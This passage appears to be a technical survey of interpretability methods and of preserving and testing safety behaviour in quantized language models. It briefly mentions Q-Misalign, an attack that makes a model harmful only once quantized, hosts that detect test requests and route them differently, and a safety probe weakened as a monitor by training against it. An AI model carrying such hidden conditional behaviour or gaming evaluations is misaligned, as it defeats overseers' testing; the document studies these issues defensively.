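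A penalty on the number of edges pushes most masks towards 0. The method then computes the average mask and keeps that share of the edges, starting with the highest masks. If four masks are 0.45, 0.35, 0.1 and 0.1, their average is 0.25, so only the first edge is kept. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have left an empty circuit. The rule preserves the sum of the masks but changes the computation, because the remaining edge now works at more than twice its trained strength and the edge at 0.35 is removed.

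The published scores are for the hard circuits. In GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter language model, Edge Pruning removed 96.6% of the edges for the task with Mary, John and the drink. With 200 examples, the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's was 0.25, compared with 0.92 for ACDC, which tests the edges one at a time, and 3.47 for a method that estimates each edge's importance from gradients. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs. Rounding therefore left good circuits, but the paper doesn't report scores for the soft masks, so the effect of rounding on the scores is unknown.

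A circuit can also be about as accurate as the model without always giving the same answers. In CodeLlama-13B, a circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million edges evaluated Boolean expressions with 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82.00% for the full model, but their answers matched on only 90% of the prompts. The choice of edges depends partly on chance. Across 12 random seeds in GPT-2 Small, the circuits were about equally faithful, but two circuits for the same task typically shared only 50–70% of their combined edges.

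### Circuits learned as hard masks

Other methods run the hard circuit throughout the search. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) drew a random soft score for each edge, rounded it at 0.5 and used the straight-through estimator for the gradient. They set removed edges to zero instead of giving them corrupted activations. When they tested ACDC's circuits in the same way, accuracy on the Mary-and-John task was 51.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own circuits, with a similar number of edges, reached 100%. The difference was smaller on a grammar task, with 85.2% for ACDC's circuits and 95.5% for theirs.

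ACDC chooses its edges using corrupted activations, so this test also changed what it means to remove an edge. Yu and colleagues argue that using corrupted activations is too lenient because they still carry much of the original information. On the Mary-and-John task, the corrupted and clean activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. But the name may account for only a small part of each activation, so this similarity isn't conclusive. Critics of zeroing object that it gives the model inputs it would never normally receive. A circuit's score therefore applies only to the replacement rule used in the test.

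*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also describes a search with hard masks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. Each node, such as a neuron or an attention channel, had a parameter between −1 and 1. A step function turned this parameter into a mask of 0 or 1, and the backward pass used the slope of a sigmoid instead. Removed nodes were fixed at their average activation.

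The circuit still changed after training. Gao and colleagues searched for the circuit size that exactly met a target loss, usually 0.15, and this size sometimes differed substantially from the size that training had produced. The hardened circuits were also often over- or underconfident, so the researchers fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits, though they write that it is unclear whether this correction is principled in general.

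| Method | Masks during the search | Final step | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge Pruning | Random, from 0 to 1 | Keep the highest masks | Hard circuit |
| Yu and colleagues | 0 or 1, with random noise | Fix each mask at 0 or 1 | Hard circuit |
| Gao and colleagues | 0 or 1 | Adjust the size, rescale the logits | Hard circuit with two fitted numbers |

The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 edges. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model made the model much worse at the task, which is evidence that the model uses them.

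Activations inside a circuit remain continuous even when its masks are hard, but describing a node as a "nested list detector" treats its value as on or off. Gao and colleagues tested such descriptions by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of two values. This often preserved performance, but some nodes needed three values, for outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. In one circuit, the signal for nesting depth was an average over the whole context, so it weakened as the text grew longer. The researchers predicted that a long nested list would make the model close one bracket instead of two, and it did. They could not have predicted this from an on-or-off description of the node. Long lists also caused the error in ordinary models of similar ability.

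### Masks that are deliberately random

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses random masks for a different purpose. It splits a network's weight matrices into simple parts and learns how much each part matters for each input. This causal importance, g, is between 0 and 1, but it isn't the mask. The mask is a random value between g and 1:

mask = g + (1 − g) × r, with r uniform between 0 and 1

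*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a later method of the same kind, in which a part with importance 1 always has a mask of 1, while a part with importance 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. Training penalises any change in the network's output, so a part can have low importance only if the output stays nearly the same across that range.

A soft mask can produce the correct output by scaling a part, even when neither keeping nor removing that part would. Random masks prevent this. Suppose the correct output is 1 and a part contributes 2. A fixed mask of 0.5 gives 1, while keeping the part gives 2 and removing it gives 0. With g = 0.5, the random mask varies from 0.5 to 1, so the output varies from 1 to 2, and any output above 1 increases the loss.

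However, a researcher's explanation would leave out every unimportant part, and random masks rarely test that case. If 100 parts have importance 0, the chance that all their masks fall below 0.1 in the same sample is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Good performance with random masks therefore doesn't guarantee good performance with all those parts removed, and the hard version needs to be tested separately.

### Features that compete during training

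Sparse autoencoders can also select features by one rule during training and another afterwards. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained them on batches of n tokens, keeping the n × k largest feature values in each batch and setting the rest to zero, so some tokens can have more than k active features and others fewer.

This makes a token's features depend on the other tokens in its batch. Suppose k is 2 and each batch has two tokens, so four values survive:

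| Token | Feature values | Kept with A | Kept with B | Kept with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3, 1 | – | 5, 4, 3 | not paired |
| B | 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0.2 | 2 | – | 2, 1.5 |
| C | 1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 | not paired | 1, 0.8 | – |

The value 1.5 counts as active when B shares a batch with C but not when it shares one with A. To remove this dependence after training, Bussmann and colleagues use a fixed threshold:

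θ = average over batches of the smallest positive value that survives

The smallest surviving values here are 2 and 0.8, so θ is 1.4. Now 1.5 is always active, but C has no active features, although it had two in training. Real batches contain thousands of tokens, so the cutoff should vary much less between them than in this example.

Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured how replacing batch selection with a fixed threshold affects reconstruction error. For one autoencoder trained on GPT-2 Small's activations, a threshold of 0.785 reduced the error from 1.162 to 1.155. The error fell in all six autoencoders, by 0.3–0.7%. That doesn't prove the threshold chooses better features, because letting more features through can also reduce the error. The change was small compared with the difference Elimadi was studying,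 between a normally trained model and one trained to resist attacks. That difference was about 0.03 under either rule.

The switch can do more harm when training gives every token exactly k features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with this TopK rule and then replaced it with a fixed threshold. At the same average number of active features, the two rules gave the same reconstruction error when that number was below the k used in training, but the threshold gave a larger error above it. This is probably because a threshold gives some tokens many more than k features, which never happened in training. Adding a second loss term with 4k active features made the two rules agree almost everywhere, but made reconstruction at k slightly worse.

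### Soft values that reveal more than their labels

A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-readable concepts from an input and then predicts the answer from those concepts. A person can read the concepts as the reasons for the answer. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) distinguishes hard models, which pass on each concept as 0 or 1, from soft ones, which pass on probabilities. It measures leakage as

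I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the answer, c the hard concepts and ĉ the soft ones. H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once c is known, so leakage is the extra information about the answer in the soft values.

Suppose a model has to tell sparrows from hawks, which are equally common, and its only concept is "has wings". Both birds have wings, but the model gives the concept a probability of 0.9 for sparrows and 0.8 for hawks. The hard concept is always 1, so it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and the model can only guess. With the soft concept, the rule "sparrow if above 0.85" is always right, so the leakage is 1 bit. The explanation "it is a sparrow because it has wings" would be false. If a user corrected a hawk's value from 0.8 to 1, the model would call it a sparrow.

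The concept predictions in this example are perfectly accurate once rounded, so checking their accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes the same point and instead proposes training simple classifiers on the concepts that should be least useful for the task. If the classifiers do better with the predicted concepts than with the true concept labels, the predictions contain extra information.

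*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found leakage even when the concepts were irrelevant to the task, and it increased with the number of random concepts. Each soft value preserves a little of the input's structure, and many together can preserve a lot. Training the concept predictor before choosing a task didn't fully prevent leakage, nor did adding spare dimensions for other information or removing correlations between concepts.

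*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a direct test for leakage, which shuffles the concept labels between training images so that they contain no information about the answer. A model that relies only on the meaning of its concepts should then score at chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, but LF-CBM leaked strongly because its final layer takes continuous concept activations as input.

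Hardening the concepts in the bird example would stop the leak, but accuracy would drop from 100% to 50%. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that models that pass information around the concepts can similarly lose much of their accuracy when that route is closed. A better remedy for the bird model would be to add a concept that separates the two species, such as "hooked beak".

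### Prompts that read as something else

Developers can steer a language model with a continuous prompt, a series of trained vectors used in place of word embeddings. A researcher can try to read such a prompt by replacing each vector with the nearest word. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) reports that the resulting text can be unrelated to the task the prompt performs. It hypothesizes that, for any chosen text, some continuous prompt yields that text when read this way and still solves an unrelated task almost as well as the best continuous prompt for that task.

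This is possible because many vectors share the same nearest word. If two words had embeddings of 0 and 1 on a line, the first word would be the nearest to every vector below 0.5, but the model could react very differently to 0 and 0.4. A simple check is to run the model on the recovered words. If the model no longer does the task, the words don't explain the prompt.

### Programs as explanations

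In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers whose hard form is itself the explanation. These transformers store information in named variables, and each attention head must choose which variables to read and which values count as a match. Training relaxes these choices with Gumbel-Softmax and gradually lowers the temperature. At the end, argmax fixes every choice and a converter turns the network into Python code. The code computes the same function as the hard network, so any mismatch is between the soft network and the hard one.

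That mismatch can be very large. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026), a soft network partway through training on addition got 90.50% of answers completely right, while the program extracted from the same checkpoint got all the answer digits right only 14.16% of the time. Annealing wasn't finished, so this isn't the loss to expect from a final program, but anyone who judged the explanation by the soft network's score would have been badly misled. Lee and colleagues therefore score the final checkpoint. Changes to the training procedure and examples raised the share of correct answers on addition from 2.73% to 76.30%.

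A hard program is also easier to check. One program, which counts how often each value appears in a list, scored 100% on a random test set but answered 6 for a list of seven 4s. Its code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers ended at 6. Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts and retrained five networks. The hard networks then answered correctly on all 335,922 possible lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols.

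But readable code doesn't explain every error, because the final layer still uses learned real-valued weights. Another program ranks values by how often they appear. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 it should return 4, 3, 1, but it returned 4, 4, 1. It had correctly counted four 4s. Without that count, 3 scored slightly higher than 4 for the second position, at 15.894 to 15.797. The weights then turned the correct count into a penalty of 8.584 for 3 but only 1.445 for 4, so 4 scored higher.

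## How can safety behaviour be kept through conversion, and which version should be tested?

The objective of standard post-training quantization has no term for refusals, so some researchers have added a safety term to it or kept the most important weights at higher precision. Others train the quantized model further to restore its safety behaviour.

### Adding safety to the objective

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits. Their method keeps the trained weights fixed and learns only how to rescale and rotate the activations before rounding. It minimises

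loss = KL(aligned, quantized) − α × KL(base, quantized)

Here KL is the KL divergence between two models' next-token probabilities. The aligned model is the finished chat model, and the base model is the same model before instruction and safety training. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the aligned one. The second pushes it away from the base model, using only the 500 tokens on which the aligned and base models differ most. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75.

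Suppose that after a harmful request the aligned model starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1, while the base model's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The loss then depends on the quantized model as follows:

| Quantized model's probability of "Sorry" | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.59 |
| 0.90 | −1.02 |
| 0.99 | −2.24 |

The loss is lower for an exact copy of the aligned model than for one that has drifted towards the base model, but it is lower still for a model that refuses more reliably than the aligned one. Wee and colleagues write that the full form of the loss, with α = 1 and every token included, is lowest when the quantized model matches the aligned one. That isn't true in the example, where the loss at α = 1 is −1.36 for an exact match and −3.04 at a probability of 0.99. The method can't change the model much, because its rescaling and rotation would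 leave an unrounded model unchanged. Anyone who uses it should still check that the model hasn't started refusing harmless requests.

The table shows accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. OSTQuant is the method that Wee and colleagues extended:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.6% | 50.0% | 69.4% |
| OSTQuant | 57.5% | 48.9% | 66.5% |
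| With the safety term | 60.1% | 49.7% | 66.8% |

For Llama-2-7B, the whole procedure took 26 minutes on one data-centre GPU, compared with 22 minutes for OSTQuant. The calibration data were 128 passages of Wikipedia text, which are very different from the test questions.

The gain on Llama-3.1 is probably smaller than it looks, because Wee and colleagues compared five values of α on this same model and test, and the other four scored 58.1% to 59.0%. Multiple-choice accuracy is also weak evidence about refusals, since Kharinaev and colleagues found that accuracy can stay the same after someone deliberately removes a model's refusals. Wee and colleagues did report better resistance to harmful instructions for Qwen2-7B.

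### Leaving some weights unrounded

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* describes a method that needs no training. It gives each weight the score

score = safety sensitivity − β × general sensitivity

A weight's sensitivity is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. The gradients for safety are computed on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and those for general ability on ordinary instructions. The method adds a similar score for fairness, keeps the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits, and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ.

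Keeping 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 bits loses most of the memory saving. The average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, more than an ordinary 8-bit model uses. Keeping only 20% at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits.

The researchers also tested the method on prompts from other sets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate on one English set was 6.1% for the original, 6.0% with AWQ and 4.3% with protection (4.8% when the method kept only 20% of the weights). In Korean, the original gave safe answers to 15.2% of harmful requests, the AWQ version to 9.6% and the protected version to 66.1%. Perfect preservation would have given 15.2%, so the method must have changed the model's behaviour in some other way.

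Xu and colleagues developed a 35-minute procedure for models with quantized caches, which also requires no training. It recovered up to 97% of the safety behaviour lost to cache quantization and typically added 0–7% to memory use.

### Repairing the model afterwards

*Q-resafe* presents a method for patching a model that someone has already quantized. It gives each prompt to the original model and to the quantized one, and labels the original's answer as preferred and the quantized model's answer as rejected. It then trains the quantized model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss is

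−log σ(β × [log(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

Here p is the probability that the patched model assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability before patching, and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. The method changes only the weights that seem most important for safety, and rounds the changes to the same low-precision format as the rest of the model.

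This needs no human labels, but it treats the original's answer as preferred even when that answer is harmful. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat at 4 bits, patched with UltraChat, a set of harmless conversations, and tested on AdvBench:

| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
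| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

UltraChat doesn't resemble the test, so these results are good evidence that the repair generalises. The paper also used two repair sets built from AdvBench examples, but those results are less convincing because AdvBench is also the test.

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, used quantization to repair a different kind of damage. Fine-tuning a chat model on new data can weaken its refusals, especially if the data include harmful examples. Q-realign starts with a probe that separates harmful from harmless requests in the activations of the original chat model. It then chooses the quantization settings for the fine-tuned model with one rule for each kind of request:

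- For a harmless request, keep the layer's output close to what it was before rounding.
- For a harmful request, minimise log(1 + exp(−probe score)), which pushes the activations further onto the harmful side of the probe's boundary.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that included 5% harmful examples, and the model then gave harmful answers to 40.4% of harmful test requests. Q-realign at 8 bits reduced this to 7.9%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 48.0% to 47.2%. Q-realign takes about 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card. The harmful requests used for calibration came from BeaverTails, and those used for testing came from AdvBench, a similar dataset.

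The results don't show that Q-realign prevents damage from rounding, because fine-tuning had caused the damage. With 4-bit weights and activations, the harmful score fell further, to 2.9%, but only because the model's output had become less coherent. Accuracy had dropped to 28.4%. The same probe may also be unreliable for monitoring the model later, because the method trained the activations to score highly on it.

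### Should developers change the objective or patch the result?

Wee and colleagues call patching "fundamentally limited", arguing that it needs extra curated data, gives up some of the efficiency of quantization, and doesn't fix the cause. The objection about data is weaker than it sounds, because Q-resafe labels its own data and worked when given ordinary conversations.

Patching also has the practical advantage that someone who downloads an already quantized model can still apply it. Wee and colleagues' method must be applied during quantization and needs both the base model and the aligned one. *Q-resafe* suggests that, for patching, another well-aligned model could supply the preferred answers if the original isn't available.

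The two camps hold similar positions. *Q-resafe* recommends work on quantization-aware training that includes safety from the start. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) proposes simulating rounding noise during safety training, or else a short round of safety training after quantization. The published results don't show which approach works better, because Wee and colleagues mainly measured multiple-choice accuracy with 4-bit weights and activations, while *Q-resafe* measured harmful answers from models with quantized weights. Each method produces a new set of weights, which needs its own safety test.

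### A test result belongs to one configuration

The same weights can look safe or unsafe depending on the decoding settings. In *Q-resafe*, the full-precision Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 0.3% in the standard test and between 18.2% and 29.8% under six other decoding settings. The paper compares the 0.3% with 42.4% for the 4-bit AWQ version, but the 42.4% comes from one of those six settings, where the full-precision model scored 25.1%. Quantization therefore accounts for about 17 points of the difference, and the decoding settings for the other 25.

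A quantized model's answers can depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. With LLM.int8(), which rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits, changing which questions shared a batch changed 0.8–6.4% of the multiple-choice answers. That was 57–119% of the number changed by quantizing the model. With NF4, which rounds only the weights, at most 0.4% changed.

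Averages were more stable than individual labels. For one model, shuffling the batches changed 35 of 520 refusal labels, but the 8-bit version's refusal rate was 9.2 points higher than the original's in one order and 10.0 points higher in the other.

The software version can affect whether a borderline result crosses a study's threshold. Ferrara found that stereotype endorsements rose by 3.5 points among the answers in which a 2.79-bit Qwen model continued the article. When Ferrara regenerated the answers with the baseline's version of llama.cpp, the rise was 2.3 points, below the study's 3-point threshold.

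A useful test report gives the exact weights file, the precision of the weights, activations and cache, the inference engine and its version, the system prompt and the decoding settings.

### Designing a before-and-after test

Both versions should answer the same prompts, because some prompts are much harder than others. The method for labelling the answers also has to work equally well on both versions. Abbas and colleagues show why with a formula:

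measured refusal rate = s × π + f × (1 − π)

Here π is the true refusal rate, s is the share of refusals that the detector catches, and f is the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as refusals. Suppose both versions refuse 60% of requests and f is zero. If s is 0.9 for the original but 0.8 for the quantized version, perhaps because rounding changed the wording of its refusals, the measured rate falls from 54% to 48% even though the true rate is the same. If s is 0.8 for both versions, the measured change is 80% of the real change, so it is zero when the true rates are equal.

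Keyword detectors often make this kind of error. Abbas and colleagues tested one that missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe and refusals that came after a long introduction. With a corrected detector, they found that 4-bit rounding lowered the refusal rate by an average of 4.7 points across the eight models. After they adjusted the figures using human labels, the drop was 3.6 points and harmful answers rose by 2.6 points.

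That adjustment assumes that answers with the same automatic labels were equally likely to be harmful at both precisions. If the share that was truly harmful were 2.6 percentage points lower at 4 bits, the rise in harmful answers would disappear. The 51 human-labelled answers that could test this were far too few to rule out such a difference.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. Abbas and colleagues measured how 4-bit rounding changed one model's accuracy on a test of spotting false answers. Accuracy rose 9.8 points when they scored each answer separately, but fell 13.6 points when the model had to choose a letter. The correct answer was always listed first, and rounding had changed how often models chose the first option. When they averaged over both orders of the answers, accuracy still fell 7.3 points, so the order explained only part of the difference between the two scoring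 methods.

A single sample can easily miss a harmful answer that the model gives only occasionally. Ferrara sampled five answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Answers to the same prompt aren't independent tests, so Ferrara calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts.

To show that one version is "no worse" than another, the tester has to choose the largest acceptable loss beforehand and then show that the 95% interval for the change excludes any larger loss. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough. Suppose the refusal rate falls by 1 point, with a 95% interval from −5 to +3. The fall isn't significant, but a loss of 5 points is still plausible, so the result fails a test with a 3-point margin.

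Under Ferrara's 3-point rule, by contrast, a version fails if stereotype endorsements rise, or rebuttals among its continuing answers fall, by at least 3 points and the interval for that change excludes zero. A small test could pass an unsafe version because its intervals would be wide and might include zero. Ferrara therefore notes that the passing results at 4 bits and above don't prove equivalence.

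Refusal tests miss stereotypes in longer writing, so the test should also include open-ended writing. It should include harmless requests that sound dangerous too, and give garbled or repeated text a separate label.

### How many prompts are enough?

Suppose the original refuses 95% of harmful requests and the tester wants to detect a fall to 90%. With n paired prompts, the standard error of the change is again about √(c/n), where c is the share of labels that change. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall of d at the usual 5% significance level, d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. This gives

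n = 2.8² × c / d²

With d = 0.05, the answer depends on how many changes cancel out:

| Refusals lost | Refusals gained | c | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 157 |
| 7.5% | 2.5% | 10% | 314 |
| 9.5% | 4.5% | 14% | 439 |

The last row shows what to expect if a refusal by one version doesn't help predict whether the other refuses the same prompt. Testing both versions on the same prompts then has no benefit, and using different prompts would take about as many for each version. With 100 prompts and a c of 10%, the chance of detecting the fall is only about 35%.

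Showing that a version is "no worse" takes more prompts. If the true change is zero and the margin is 3 points, the same formula with d = 0.03 gives 436 prompts for a c of 5% and 871 for a c of 10%. The tester also has to allow for the number of versions tested. At the 5% level, 20 unchanged versions will produce one false alarm on average, so Abbas and colleagues used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons.

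### What do hosts and developers disclose?

Many people use open models through a hosting company, and the hosted copy may differ from the published weights. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes several ways this can happen. An honest host may use a different engine or split text into tokens differently. Another may serve an 8-bit or 4-bit version without clearly saying so, or have a few badly configured servers among many good ones. A dishonest host could substitute another model, or detect test requests and send only those to the published one.

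Outsiders can compare the host's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, but they can't tell from a difference alone what caused it. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest hosts choose their own temperatures, sampling cutoffs and system prompts, usually without documenting them. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about retrieval, tools and other changes in the serving software.

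Detecting undisclosed 4-bit weights can also take many requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number as

m = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

where δ is the accepted chance of missing the switch, ε is the share of requests that go to the 4-bit version, and q is the chance that one 4-bit answer gives it away. If ε is 20%, q is 10% and δ is 5%, the auditor needs about 150 requests. The paper found that q depends on the model and the choice of prompts.

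*Broken on Arrival* (2026), a paper on non-working quantized files in public collections, lists other checks. The Kimi Vendor Verifier tests third-party hosts of one model family, and another project tests whether a GGUF file can be reproduced bit for bit from the publisher's full-precision file. The paper also cites a study that found output-based checks unreliable when a host uses quantized weights or substitutes another model only some of the time. A bit-for-bit match is stronger evidence of a file's origin than an output-based check, but it doesn't show that the file is safe.

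According to Ferrara, the evaluations published with a model are usually of the full-precision version. Developers who train a model for low-precision release can avoid this mismatch by testing the files they release.

In the op-ed on audited and shipped models, Ferrara connects the problem to the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. Ferrara argues that because such rules increasingly depend on evaluations, an evaluation should specify the configuration that users will get. Ferrara cites no provision of either law on compressed versions, so this is a proposal rather than evidence of what the laws require.

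Stating the measured number of bits per weight, not just the label, would avoid confusion about a model's precision. The op-ed says that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. Ferrara's technical paper reports the opposite for its own versions, which stored up to 44% more bits per weight than their labels suggested.

### Retest every version, or screen first?

The argument for retesting every version is that no quick measurement reliably predicts which ones are unsafe. The effect of rounding depends on the exact errors, so finding that an AWQ version is safe is only weak evidence that a GPTQ version of the same model is safe. Kadadekar found that some versions refused much less often even though their general quality had held up. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) also cites a deliberate attack, Q-Misalign, which produces a model that is harmless at full precision and harmful once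 quantized, so testing the original can't reveal the problem.

The reason to screen versions with short checks is to save compute. One model may have a dozen quantized versions, each of which can run with several engines and cache formats. Prasad and Pal found little harm from 4-bit rounding in most models, and no version at 4.0 bits or more failed in Ferrara's tests. Ferrara's open-ended tests took 361 GPU-hours, compared with 26 for the short checks, although the short checks covered fewer versions. The short checks also flagged all three versions that lost rebuttals when continuing the article, but only because other behaviours changed. The 2.27-bit Qwen version dropped 20 points on BBQ, and the other two versions showed changes of 3 to 8 points.

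The disagreement is mostly about the long tests. A few hundred harmful prompts with short answers take little computing time, and Kadadekar's screen based on the wording of refusals needs the same answers, so it is reasonable to run a paired refusal test on every version that a developer releases or a host serves. Open-ended tests and human labelling can go first to the riskiest versions: those below about 4 bits, those with a heavily quantized cache, small models, and any version that does worse on the short test.
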